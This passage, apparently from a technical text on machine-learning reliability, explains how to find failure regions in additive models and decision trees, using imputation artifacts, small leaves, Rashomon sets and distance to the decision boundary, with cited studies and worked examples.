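Much of the work on finding such flaws uses explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model developed at Microsoft. As Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, the fitting program repeatedly cycles through the features, fitting a shallow decision tree to one feature at a time to reduce the remaining error. It repeats this process on different subsamples of the data and averages the results. Each finished curve is a lookup table with many small steps, so it can jump suddenly.

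Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) examined such jumps in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (GAMs are generalised additive models). One of their datasets covers 24,508 intensive-care patients, about 12% of whom died. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and the boosting machine's curve for it shows a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. No bodily process would make 332 so much safer than the values next to it. The drop appears because doctors had usually not taken the measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332.

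The drop identifies a failure region, because the model gives someone whose measured value really is 332 the low risk of the healthy patients whom nobody tested. Smoothing the curve doesn't fix this. When Chang and colleagues fitted the same data with splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces), the curve could not follow the drop and underestimated the risk from 300 to 600, so smoothing spread an error at one value over a wider range. The heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia data were a similar fault, but they were easier to spot because zero is outside the normal range.

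Dips in a curve at round numbers are another clue. In the same intensive-care data, the boosting machine's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above a threshold receive more aggressive care and die less often. If so, the dips would mislead a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat, just as the asthma pattern would.

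Their own simulations weaken this explanation. They kept the real patients' features but generated new outcomes from a smooth curve, so no treatment threshold could have affected those outcomes. Tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The dips in the real data may reflect treatment, but the fitting method can produce similar ones by itself. A dip at a round number is therefore a reason to ask the doctors or the database staff about it, but doesn't establish its cause.

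The ends of a curve are unreliable because they are fitted to few patients. A tree-based curve stays flat beyond its last step, so a patient with a blood pressure of 260 may get the same contribution as one at 230. A spline continues in the same direction, and Chang and colleagues find that splines extrapolate too confidently where data are scarce. Neither behaviour is evidence about patients with such extreme values. If curves fitted to different subsamples spread apart towards the end of the range, a reader can see where there is too little data to determine the curve.

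However, narrow error bands can be misleading. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) presents an additive model with a 95% band around each curve, calculated by assuming that the errors in different parameters are independent. For the weight and waist measurements, which have a correlation of 0.95, this assumption would make the bands about 3.2 times too narrow.

### Different curves from the same data

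Chang and colleagues' main finding is that equally accurate additive models can have very different curves. They compared several fitting methods on ten datasets. The four best, with average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, were explainable boosting machines, single-split trees fitted with the boosting program XGBoost, splines, and a method that produces flat curves with few jumps by penalising changes between neighbouring values.

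Three models that predict reoffending had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5% on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. Race had a strong effect in the spline model but almost none in a boosting machine that always improves whichever feature reduces the error most. The spline curve for length of stay rose steeply, while length of stay made no difference under the flat-curve method. Someone who read only one of these models could conclude that the data contain no racial bias or a lot of it, depending on the model.

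Race may still influence the predictions despite having almost no curve, because a model that concentrates on a few strong features may pick up the effect of race through a correlated one, such as a postcode. Chang and colleagues also measured how leaving out weaker features affected different groups. On census data about income, the selective boosting machine's prediction error was 5% higher overall than the standard one's, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". The result for the Florida data is less convincing, since the largest increase was 6%, among 31 Asian defendants, and the error for 11 Native American defendants fell.

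Chang and colleagues tested which method's curves come closest to the truth by using data whose true curves they knew. They fitted a model by one method, used its predictions to generate new outcomes for the real patients, and then checked how well each method recovered that model's curves. Methods tended to do best on data generated by a model of their own kind. Since nobody knows which kind of model a real dataset resembles, they scored each method from 0 to 100 by its worst result over five generating models. On average over six datasets, the flat-curve method scored 53.8, XGBoost's single-split trees 52.2, the explainable boosting machine 38.1 and splines 35.1.

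They nevertheless recommend the two tree-based methods, after adding up ranks for six properties, including accuracy, the use of many features and the ability to reveal data anomalies. Caruana, who helped develop explainable boosting machines, co-wrote the paper. The recommendation is reasonable for finding flaws in the data, because a method that can't fit a jump can't reveal one, but it gives less reason to trust any particular jump.

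Fitting the same data with two or three methods and comparing the curves is an easy way to find possible errors. The ranges where the curves diverge are worth checking, although this comparison misses any fault that all the methods share.

### Simpler and constrained curves

In recent work, Koike argues that the curves of standard boosting machines are too irregular to check easily against expert knowledge. On *Titanic* passenger data, the curves for age and fare fluctuate so much that any trend is hard to see. Koike's alternative model is a sum of terms, each covering a pair of features. Each term is a single hill or valley with a centre, a height, an orientation and a width in each direction. Three such terms are enough for a usable *Titanic* model, and one of them is a peak for women in first class.

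The simplification had mixed effects on accuracy. With 15 terms, Koike's model had an error of 66.0 on the bicycle-rental data, about a third lower than a boosting machine with single-feature curves but higher than one with feature pairs. On Californian house prices, its error was 0.589, compared with 0.550 for the single-feature boosting machine. The result also depends on the random starting point, so Koike ran the fitting ten times for each fit and kept the best run.

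Each of these hill-shaped terms shrinks towards zero away from its centre, so the model returns to a fixed baseline score for inputs far enough outside the support. This prevents a runaway prediction like the one for hypothermia, but it would also give a baseline risk to a patient who is in danger because of their extreme values.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) reduces each curve to a few thresholds. For classification, a numerical feature gets at most one low and one high cutoff. The program takes candidate cutoffs from the training data, tests whether patients beyond each one have an unusual rate of the outcome, and keeps the cutoff with the largest effect on each side. For patients with a liver disease, it chose "bilirubin of at least 5.94". Of the 62 patients at or above that level, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients.

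A doctor can see a possible failure region in that rule. The normal maximum for bilirubin is 1.2, so a patient at 3 has more than twice that but gets the same contribution from this feature as a healthy person. Zhao and Welsch caution that their cutoffs are not diagnostic thresholds. On each of six datasets, their model's average AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than a boosting machine's and higher than logistic regression's.

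A missing value triggers no rule in their default model. This avoids the false dip at 332, because patients without a measurement are no longer coded the same as patients who really have that value. But an unmeasured bilirubin then counts the same as a normal one, which is dangerous if doctors had no time to test the sickest patients. If missingness predicts the outcome, the model can include a separate rule for it.

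Another approach keeps the curves flexible but forces them to be monotone, so that, for example, risk never falls as a dose rises. One can do this after fitting by replacing each stretch that goes the wrong way with its average. For example, contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 if equal numbers of patients received each dose. Salvadé and Hillel instead enforce the requirement at every step of the fitting, so that the other curves can adapt.

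They tested their method on about 81,000 trips in London, predicting whether people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. They required that longer travel times and higher costs always make a mode less attractive, and that an extra minute matter more on a short trip than on a long one. The unconstrained curve for cycling time had broken the first requirement, and the constraints corrected it. Cross-entropy, a measure of error that weights confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.6734 without constraints to 0.6757 with all of them. It was 0.6792 with smooth, monotone curves but no requirement about short and long trips.

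Salvadé and Hillel found that the data did not support the requirement about short trips for bus and rail times, and they imposed the opposite one. The original requirement was based on plausible expert knowledge that was apparently wrong for these two modes. If they had enforced it without checking the data, the curves would have looked reasonable to anyone who shared the assumption. A monotone constraint can hide a data flaw in the same way, since it flattens the dips that would have made a reader suspicious.

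Monotone curves don't always produce monotone predictions. A model with three or more classes calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the scores are 0 for walking, x for taking the bus and 2x − 4 for driving, where x is a feature. The bus score rises with x, but the probability of taking the bus rises from 50% at x = 0 to 79% at x = 2, then falls back to 50% at x = 4 because the driving score rises twice as fast. Salvadé and Hillel avoid this by letting each constrained feature affect the score of only one class.

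### What an edit can break

A suspicious stretch of curve is easy to change, but it is hard to know what else the edit affects. The model only looks up a contribution for each feature value and adds the contributions, so an editor can flatten a dip or redraw a tail without refitting the model. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an interactive visual tool for such edits.

The dip at 332 shows how an obvious repair can make a model worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients have the value 332 in their records. For 900 of them, doctors never took the measurement, and their true risk is 3%. The other 100 had a real reading of 332, and their risk is 12%. A model that has no feature to distinguish the two groups predicts the average, 3.9%, which is too low for the measured patients. If an editor fills in the dip to match the neighbouring values, everyone at 332 gets a predicted risk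 of 12%. That is correct for the 100 measured patients but four times the true risk for the other 900, and the average squared gap between predicted and true risk grows tenfold. The edit moves the failure region from one group to the other, and only a new feature recording whether the measurement was taken can separate them.

Correlated features make the effects of an edit even harder to predict, because fitting adjusts each curve to work with the others. Chang and colleagues removed race from the boosting machine for the census data and refitted it. The overall error rose by only 0.15%, but the error for the 311 people in the Native American category rose by 5.6%.

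Even after a feature's curve is edited or deleted, other features may also carry some of its effect. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned the settings of a boosting machine on similar census data to reduce the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They conclude that the model relies less on sex, but the smaller curve only partly supports this, because features such as occupation could now account for some of the effect.

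An editor who removes a term must therefore decide whether to refit the others. In the earlier example with weights of 3 on body weight and −1 on waist, deleting the waist term without refitting raises the score of an ordinary heavy patient from 4 to 6. Refitting brings it back to 4.1, because the weight on body weight falls from 3 to 2.05. If the −1 was only a product of the correlation, refitting is the right repair. But if the editor removed the term because its effect was wrong for the intended use, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, correlated features can take over that effect during refitting, as Caruana warned.

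## Decision trees: errors visible in leaves and splits

Changing the prediction at one leaf of a decision tree affects only the patients in that leaf, so a reader can examine a tree leaf by leaf. The conditions along the path to a leaf show which patients it covers. To judge its prediction, a reader also needs to know how many training patients reached it and what happened to them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital fitted the toy tree from the first section to 1,000 patients:

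| Conditions | Prediction | Training patients | Had an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 55, pressure up to 160 | Low risk | 522 | 21 (4%) |
| Age under 55, pressure over 160 | High risk | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| Age 55 or over, pressure up to 130 | Low risk | 300 | 36 (12%) |
| Age 55 or over, pressure over 130 | High risk | 175 | 112 (64%) |

The tree misclassifies 120 of these patients, and 63 of the errors are false alarms in the last leaf. If new patients resemble the old ones, that leaf has an error rate of about 36%, which makes it a failure region at a cut-off of 20%. The second leaf has no errors, but only three patients reached it.

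### Errors in small leaves

Researchers call a leaf or rule a disjunct, because a tree predicts "high risk" for patients who meet the conditions of one high-risk leaf or another. A disjunct's size is the number of training cases it classifies correctly, so the four toy leaves have sizes 501, 3, 264 and 112. A small disjunct correctly classifies only a few training cases.

Weiss (2010), in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, measured how concentrated errors are in such leaves. The study ran C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, on 30 data sets of 57 to 21,280 cases each. Weiss switched off pruning, which cuts back unreliable branches, so the program kept splitting until each leaf held a single class wherever the features allowed it. Each result is an average over ten runs, which trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

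One data set, Vote, records how 435 members of the US Congress voted, and the tree predicts each member's party from those votes. The average tree had about 50 leaves, 45 of them smaller than size 10, and misclassified 6.9% of the test cases. Leaves of size 0 to 4 contained 5.1% of the correctly classified test cases but 73% of the misclassified ones. That is about two of each in a typical run, so predictions from these leaves were about as likely to be wrong as right. The error rate in the larger leaves was about 2%, and the largest leaf had no test errors.

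To compare data sets, Weiss sorts the leaves from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative percentage of errors against the cumulative percentage of correct cases. If errors were equally common in leaves of every size, the curve would follow the diagonal. Error concentration is the fraction of the area above the diagonal that lies under the curve. It is 1 if the smallest leaves contain all the errors and no correct cases, and −1 if the largest do.

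Error concentration is closely related to AUC. If A is the probability that a randomly chosen error fell in a smaller leaf than a randomly chosen correct case, counting ties as half, then error concentration is 2A − 1. For Vote it is .848, which gives A = 92%. The 30 data sets range from .874 to .040, with an average of .471. These six show the spread:

| Data set | Test error | Errors in the smallest leaves* | Error concentration |
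|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 0.3% | 75.0% | .874 |
| Vote | 6.9% | 73.0% | .848 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 16.3% | 28.7% | .424 |
| German (credit) | 31.7% | 17.8% | .356 |
| Blackjack | 27.8% | 18.6% | .108 |
| Market2 | 46.3% | 10.3% | .040 |

*The smallest leaves that together hold 10% of the correctly classified test cases.

The ten data sets with the lowest error rates also have the ten highest error concentrations. Weiss attributes this to the broad patterns in problems that are easy to learn. The tree captures these patterns in large, accurate leaves, and the remaining errors fall in the small ones. Adding data has a similar effect. When Weiss increased the training share from 10% to 90% of each data set, the average error fell from 23.4% to 18.4% and the average error concentration rose from .347 to .471. Ripper, a program that learns rules instead of trees, had its ten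 highest error concentrations on the same ten data sets, so the pattern probably comes from the data more than from C4.5.

Leaf size is of little use for finding errors in data sets like Market2 and Blackjack. The largest Blackjack leaf correctly classified 1,989 training cases, yet errors were spread almost evenly over leaves of all sizes. This would be expected if the features leave much of the outcome undetermined, because large leaves would then be as noisy as small ones. A reader can check whether leaf size is useful for a given data set by plotting Weiss's curve on test data.

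The curve can also help decide which leaves count as small. In *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, an earlier version of the research, Weiss and Hirsh (2000) suggest a threshold between 4 and 16 for Vote and none for data sets like Market2. A fixed threshold wouldn't work everywhere. On one large data set, leaves of the same small size had much lower error rates when the program had more training data.

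### Why small leaves cannot simply be deleted

When a leaf is deleted, its patients still need a prediction from another leaf. For example, a small leaf might label patients over 70 with very low blood pressure as high risk and be wrong about 40% of them. If the hospital deletes that leaf, these patients join a large low-risk leaf, and the tree is wrong about the other 60% instead. Weiss reports that when earlier researchers eliminated all small disjuncts (rules that cover few training cases), the cases those rules had covered became even more likely to be misclassified.

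Small leaves often represent rare but real exceptions, but they can also come from noise, such as wrongly recorded outcomes, and the number of cases in a leaf can't show which. When Weiss and Hirsh replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones, the average leaf size, weighted by the number of cases each leaf handled, shrank to a ninth of its original value in the data sets with low error rates.

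Pruning replaces a branch with a single leaf when the branch doesn't seem to improve predictions enough. On the Vote data set, it reduced the tree from 48 leaves to 10 and the test error from 6.9% to 5.3%. Errors were still concentrated in small leaves, with an error concentration of .712. Over all 30 data sets, pruning reduced the average error from 18.4% to 17.5% and the average error concentration from .471 to .335. For the eight data sets where errors had been least concentrated, pruning increased the error overall.

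Pruning can make failure regions harder to see, because it moves doubtful cases into larger leaves that would otherwise be more accurate. Weiss tested trees that made predictions only for cases in their largest leaves. When those leaves covered half of the training cases, the average error was 11.4% without pruning and 12.9% with it. Pruned trees did better only when the leaves in use covered more than 80% of the cases. A hospital that can refer doubtful patients to a doctor may therefore do better with the unpruned tree. But that tree will be hard to read in full, because unpruned trees can be very large. The one for the census data had 8,434 leaves.

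### How much a leaf's count can support

Suppose a leaf has a true error rate p. The chance that it makes no errors on n fresh cases, meaning cases that played no part in building the tree, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Fresh cases, all classified correctly | Upper limit on the error rate |
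|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n. A leaf that is usually wrong can still make three correct predictions in a row.

Training counts are weaker evidence than this, because the program chose the splits to make the leaves pure. Imagine 300 patients who each have a 30% chance of an event, whatever their features. If the program can divide them into 100 groups of three, it should find two or three groups in which everyone had an event (100 × 0.3³ = 2.7). It would label those groups high risk with no training errors, but the label would be wrong for 70% of new patients, which is above even the 63% limit. Pure leaves also had little predictive value on Market2, a real data set. The program split it as far as it could, and the resulting tree misclassified 46.3% of the test cases.

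One remedy is to run held-out patients through the finished tree and print their counts beside the training counts. But a leaf with three of the 1,000 training patients will receive about one of 300 held-out patients, so the leaves that most need checking get the fewest held-out cases. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, study a method that prunes using held-out cases and removes any branch that none of them reach, on the assumption that the branch arose by chance. This can also remove a correct branch for a rare kind of patient.

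Another approach is to make the leaf's estimate more cautious. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, describe the Laplace estimate, which adds one imaginary case of each class. A leaf where all three patients had an event then gets an estimated risk of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80% instead of 100%. If the leaf had 300 patients and all had an event, the estimate would be 99.7%. But the Laplace estimate pulls the risk towards one half, which makes little sense for a rare event. Weiss describes an alternative by Ross Quinlan, the creator of C4.5, that uses the class mix among nearby training cases, meaning those that fail at most one of the leaf's conditions.

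A leaf's error rate also depends on the class it predicts. Weiss and Provost grew trees on 26 data sets with two classes, one usually rarer than the other. Leaves that predicted the rarer class averaged 8.8 training cases, compared with 27.4 for the others, and their predictions were wrong 33.9% of the time, compared with 13.8%. Small leaves explain only part of this gap, because the rarity of the class also raises the error rate. If 1% of patients have an event, a tree with random splits and random labels will be wrong in 99% of its high-risk predictions but only 1% of its low-risk ones. A small leaf that predicts a rare event therefore deserves particular suspicion.

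### Staircases

Even with unlimited data, a small tree makes errors when the true boundary is slanted, because each split tests one feature and so cuts parallel to an axis. Suppose two features each run from 0 to 1, patients are spread evenly over the resulting square, and a patient is high risk exactly when the second feature is greater than the first. The true boundary is then the square's diagonal.

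Let a tree cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width, and then split each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree has 2k leaves, and its boundary is a staircase. Within each strip, the diagonal and the horizontal split form two right triangles, one on each side of the crossing, where the tree is wrong. Both short sides of each triangle have length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). With two triangles in each of k strips, the total misclassified area is

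2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

For k = 4, the tree has 8 leaves and misclassifies 1/16 of the square (6.25%). For k = 16, it has 32 leaves and misclassifies 1/64 (about 1.6%). All misclassified points lie within a vertical distance of 1/(2k) from the diagonal, which is 0.125 for the smaller tree and 0.031 for the larger one. A short distance between a patient and the nearest leaf with the other label is therefore a useful warning sign in this example.

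Halving the staircase's error takes twice as many leaves, so each has less data on average. With 320 training patients, the larger tree has about 20 per strip, spaced about 0.05 apart vertically on average. The diagonal rises only 0.06 within a strip, so the data barely determine where to split it. The leaf in the bottom-left corner covers 1/512 of the square and would contain fewer than one patient on average.

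A reader can recognise a staircase in the printed rules by repeated splits on the same two features, with thresholds that move together. For example, a tree that alternates between height and weight, with higher weight thresholds for taller people, is probably approximating a limit on weight relative to height. A new feature combining the two may replace the whole staircase with one split. In the square, the difference between the two features does this exactly, because a patient is high risk when that difference is above zero.

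### Leaves that cover empty space

A large leaf can also be unreliable for some of its patients. The toy tree's third leaf covers everyone aged 55 or over with a pressure between 60 and 130. If all 300 of its training patients had pressures above 100, more than half of that range is empty. The tree still predicts "low risk" for a 75-year-old with a pressure of 85, and the prediction looks well supported because the leaf contains 300 patients, even though none of them had a pressure near 85. This patient belongs to the failure region described in the first section.

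Printing the lowest and highest training value of each feature beside the leaf's conditions would expose this gap. The check needs to include features that aren't in those conditions. A path with three tests restricts at most three features, which leaves at least 43 of the 46 features in the pneumonia data unrestricted. The leaf's patients might all be men, for example, even though sex isn't in its conditions. Ranges would still miss unusual combinations, such as a high body weight with a very small waist.

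There can be a smaller gap in the training data at each split. If the closest pressures on either side of the toy tree's second threshold were 124 and 136, any threshold between them would classify the training patients identically. The program may have chosen 130 only because its convention is to use the midpoint, and that choice would give older patients with pressures of 127 and 133 different predictions.

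Some leaves contain no training cases. When C4.5 splits on a categorical feature, it creates a branch for every possible value, including values that no training case at that node has. Suppose a tree splits 12 patients by blood group and none of them is AB. The class frequency in the AB leaf is 0/0, so the leaf's label must come from elsewhere, usually the majority class of the parent node. On the Vote data set, leaves with zero or one training case produced 75% of the errors made by leaves with fewer than 10. In Bands, one of Weiss and Provost's data sets, the 389 leaves that predicted the more common class held an average of 0.3 training cases each, so most must have been empty.

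A program that allows only yes-or-no splits hides these cases. If it tests whether the blood group is O, a patient with AB goes to the "no" branch with everyone else who isn't O, and the leaf's count doesn't show that the group is new. To find that out, the reader would have to compare the patient's values with those of the training cases in that leaf.

### Equally good trees that disagree

A tree's splits can look more certain than they are, because a slightly different sample may produce different splits. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), a study of medical applications, describes a common case in which a hospital trains a tree on a small data set, retrains it as records accumulate, and finds that the new tree differs notably from the old one.

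Many trees can fit the same sample equally well. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, constructed every tree that made no errors on 20 training examples. Each example had five yes-or-no features, so there were 32 possible inputs, and the right answer followed a known logical rule. The smallest tree that can express the rule has eight tests. An average of 377 trees with eight tests fitted the training examples perfectly, but only about 18 of those were also right on the other 12 inputs. With 13 tests, the figures were 5,069 and 67. The training counts could not distinguish the correct trees from the rest, because every leaf in every tree was pure. The smallest tree was not always the best choice either, since trees with seven tests were more accurate on average than trees with six.

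Listing every tree is much harder with realistic data. For depth 4 and only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. Researchers therefore look for the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best. For trees, the usual score is the number of training errors plus a penalty for each leaf, and a tree belongs to the set if

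score ≤ (1 + ε) × best score

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) showed how to find the complete Rashomon set for small trees on real problems. Earlier methods needed yes-or-no features, so users usually reduced a measurement such as blood pressure to a few thresholds. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) can consider every threshold, and it saves time by ruling out many of them together. Suppose a tree must score 75 or less to be included, and the best tree with a certain first split scores 85. Moving that split past eight patients can lower the score by at most eight, to 77, so the program can skip every threshold in between.

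Heile and colleagues found that using only a few thresholds missed many good trees and some of the patients about whom good trees disagree. As the program added thresholds, it usually found the important features early, while the number of cases with conflicting predictions took longer to settle. A complete search is still slow, taking about 39 hours on the census data, although an approximate version took under five minutes. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) uses a representation that allows guarantees about the whole set without listing its trees.

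Two trees disagree only in the boxes where a leaf of one overlaps a differently labelled leaf of the other, which makes their disagreement easy to describe. Suppose training on another sample moves the toy tree's age split from 55 to 58 and changes nothing else. The two trees then disagree only about patients aged 55 to 57 with pressures between 130 and 160. For each patient in that box, one of the trees gives the wrong class.

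*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement among many trees by a conflict ratio, the share of trees that vote with the minority on a given input. If 70 trees predict that a patient is at high risk and 30 predict low risk, the ratio is 0.3. Whichever class is right, at least 30% of the trees are wrong about that patient. The conflict ratio is a lower limit on the chance that a tree picked at random from the set is wrong, and computing it doesn't require knowing the patient's outcome.

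Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with two features. Half of the points lay in two separate clouds, one for each class, and the other half lay in a central cloud where the classes were completely mixed. The trees' predictions should therefore divide evenly between the classes in the centre and agree elsewhere. When the researchers trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only settings such as depth and the random seed, the trees behaved too similarly and much of the conflict went undetected. Training 200 trees, each on 800 points drawn with replacement from the same sample, came close to the expected pattern.

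In a second test, on American employment data, trees trained on one fixed sample again revealed the least conflict. The best tree was 77.6% accurate, and the researchers kept every tree whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of that. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from less accurate trees, and a narrower margin would show more clearly which predictions the best trees disagree on.

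A prediction can have low conflict and still be unsafe. If 30% of a large group of similar patients have an event, nearly every good tree will predict low risk for all of them and be wrong for 30% of them. The conflict ratio is near zero because the data clearly favour one class, even though the error rate is high. The class counts in the leaf would reveal this error, so a reader needs both the counts and the conflict ratio.

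Trees can also agree because they learned from the same misleading records. For example, accurate trees could all make the same error about the pneumonia patients with asthma. Retraining on resampled hospital records would not reveal the problem, because the new samples would contain the same pattern.

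## Errors near the decision boundary

Some of the worst errors are far from the decision boundary, and a prediction close to it may be stable and correct. The boundary is still an obvious place to look for mistakes because retraining can change the predictions near it. For example, if retraining moves a tree's age split from 55 to 58, the patients whose predictions change are all close to the split.

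### Close, unstable or wrong

An input is close to the boundary if a small change in its features would change the predicted class. A prediction is unstable if it might change when someone measures the same patient again or refits the model to a new sample from the same source. A prediction is wrong if it doesn't match the outcome.

An input can be close to the decision boundary and still be classified reliably. Suppose a tree predicts who may vote in an election with a minimum age of 18. Someone who turned 18 yesterday is one day from the boundary, but their date of birth is on record, any large sample would put the split in the same place, and the prediction is right.

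A prediction can be unstable even when it is correct and far from the decision boundary. Three models of body weight and waist fitted typical patients almost equally well, and we can have each predict high risk for scores above 3. The model with weights of 3 and −1 gives the heavy patient with a very small waist a score of 8, far above the cut-off. Another sample might have produced the model with weights of 1 and 1, which gives the same patient a score of 0. If the patient is in fact at high risk, the first model is right, but only because of the sample it happened to be fitted to.

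The temperature model misclassifies the hypothermic patient at 32°C, even though the patient is 6.5 degrees from the decision boundary and has a predicted risk of only 0.006%. The prediction is also stable, because a model trained on another sample consisting mostly of fevers would predict much the same risk.

Research on adversarial examples and research on counterfactual explanations both measure how little an input has to change to get a different predicted class. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024) point out in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers* that people who study adversarial examples treat the new prediction as a mistake, while people who write counterfactual explanations, such as "a slightly higher income would have got you the loan", treat it as correct.

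### Errors that no classifier can avoid

With r(x) again as the true share of patients at x who have an event, the best possible classifier predicts whichever outcome is more common and has an error of

min(r(x), 1 − r(x))

Where r(x) is one half, either prediction is wrong half the time, and no classifier with the same features can do better. If r changes gradually, the best classifier's boundary runs through these points, and its error is highest there. If r jumps from 0 to 1, as it does at the voting age, the best classifier makes no errors on either side.

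A fitted boundary in the wrong place can do worse than half. Suppose risk depends only on blood pressure p, with r = 1/(1 + e^(−(p − 150)/10)), and a model puts its boundary at 160 instead of 150:

| Pressure | True risk | Prediction | Model's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | Low | 27% | 27% |
| 150 | 50% | Low | 50% | 50% |
| 159 | 71% | Low | 71% | 29% |
| 161 | 75% | High | 25% | 25% |
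| 180 | 95% | High | 5% | 5% |

The patients at 159 and 161 are equally close to the model's boundary, but the model is almost three times as likely to be wrong about the one at 159. Moving the boundary to 150 would improve predictions for patients between 150 and 160, but not for the patient at 150.

A hospital may also move the boundary on purpose. Suppose it considers a missed event nine times as bad as a false alarm. If r is the probability of the event, the expected loss is 9r for predicting "low risk" and 1 − r for predicting "high risk". These are equal at r = 0.1, so the hospital should predict high risk when r is above 0.1. Just above this boundary, about 90% of the high-risk predictions are false alarms because of how the hospital weighted the two errors.

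### Distance in a linear model

Changing an input x by δ changes a linear score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given straight-line length d, the one that points along w changes the score most, by d‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). To reach the boundary, the change has to cancel the whole score w·x + b, so

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Purdue University's *ECE595 / STAT598*, a set of machine-learning lecture notes, also gives the nearest point on the boundary:

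x* = x − (w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the point x = (2, 2) has a score of 6 + 8 − 10 = 4. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so x is 4/5 = 0.8 from the decision boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1.52, 1.36), where the score is 4.56 + 5.44 − 10 = 0.

A different question is how far the boundary is if every feature may change by up to the same amount ε. Each feature can then move the score by at most ε times the size of its weight. The changes add up, so the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is

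ε = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

In the example, this is 4/7, or about 0.57, and the boundary point is (1.43, 1.43). If only one feature may change, the required change is the score divided by that feature's weight, so the second feature would have to fall by 4/4 = 1, or the first by 4/3, about 1.33.

Distance from the boundary is different from confidence. Doubling every weight and the constant doesn't change the boundary or any point's distance from it, but in a logistic regression it raises the predicted probability at (2, 2) from 98.2% to 99.97%.

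The distance to the boundary also depends on the features' units. The first section's toy linear model gives a 60-year-old with a pressure of 140 a score of 0.2, and the straight-line formula puts this patient 4.5 from the boundary, in a mixture of years and units of pressure. Measuring age in months changes the distance to 9.9, although the patient and model are the same. Standardising the features removes this dependence on units. It is often more useful to consider only the feature that could really vary. This patient's age is known, and the pressure would have to fall by 0.2/0.02 = 10 to reach the boundary. If repeated readings are normally distributed around 140 with a standard deviation of 8, about 11% of them will fall below 130 and change the prediction. This percentage measures the prediction's instability, which the distance alone does not.

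### Distance in a tree

Crossing the nearest threshold in a tree may not change the prediction, because the leaf on the other side can have the same label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, work with the box that each leaf covers. For every leaf with a different label from the current one, they calculate each feature's gap from the box's range, which is zero if the patient's value is inside the range and otherwise the distance to its nearer end. The largest gap is the equal-change distance to that leaf. The smallest such distance over all the differently labelled leaves is the distance to the boundary.

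In the toy tree, a 53-year-old with a pressure of 120 is at low risk. There are two high-risk leaves:

| High-risk leaf | Shortfall in age | Shortfall in pressure | Largest shortfall | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 55, pressure over 160 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Age 55 or over, pressure over 130 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10.2 |

The patient is only two years below the age threshold, but crossing it would leave the prediction at "low risk". The distance to the boundary is 10, or slightly more, since the leaf requires a pressure over 130. The doctor would learn more from seeing the two shortfalls separately than from the combined number. They show that after the patient's 55th birthday, a reading just over ten units higher would change the class.

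The computation takes one pass over the leaves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the straight-line distance can be computed just as quickly, by squaring the same shortfalls, adding them and taking the square root.

Additive models with stepped curves are harder. If each feature can change by up to ε independently, the lowest reachable score is the sum of each curve's lowest point within ε of the patient's value. If the limit is instead on straight-line distance, changing one feature leaves less room to change the others. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a change within a given distance can flip the class is then NP-complete, meaning that a solution is easy to verify but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof treats the problem as packing a knapsack, where each feature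 is an item whose weight depends on the distance to its next step and whose value is the drop in score there.

### Boundary-value testing

Software testers check a threshold by running the program on inputs just below, at and just above it. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) describes this technique as simple and very effective against a common type of defect. According to ASTQB's *Chapter 4*, part of a syllabus for software testers, the typical defects are boundaries set too high, set too low or left out.

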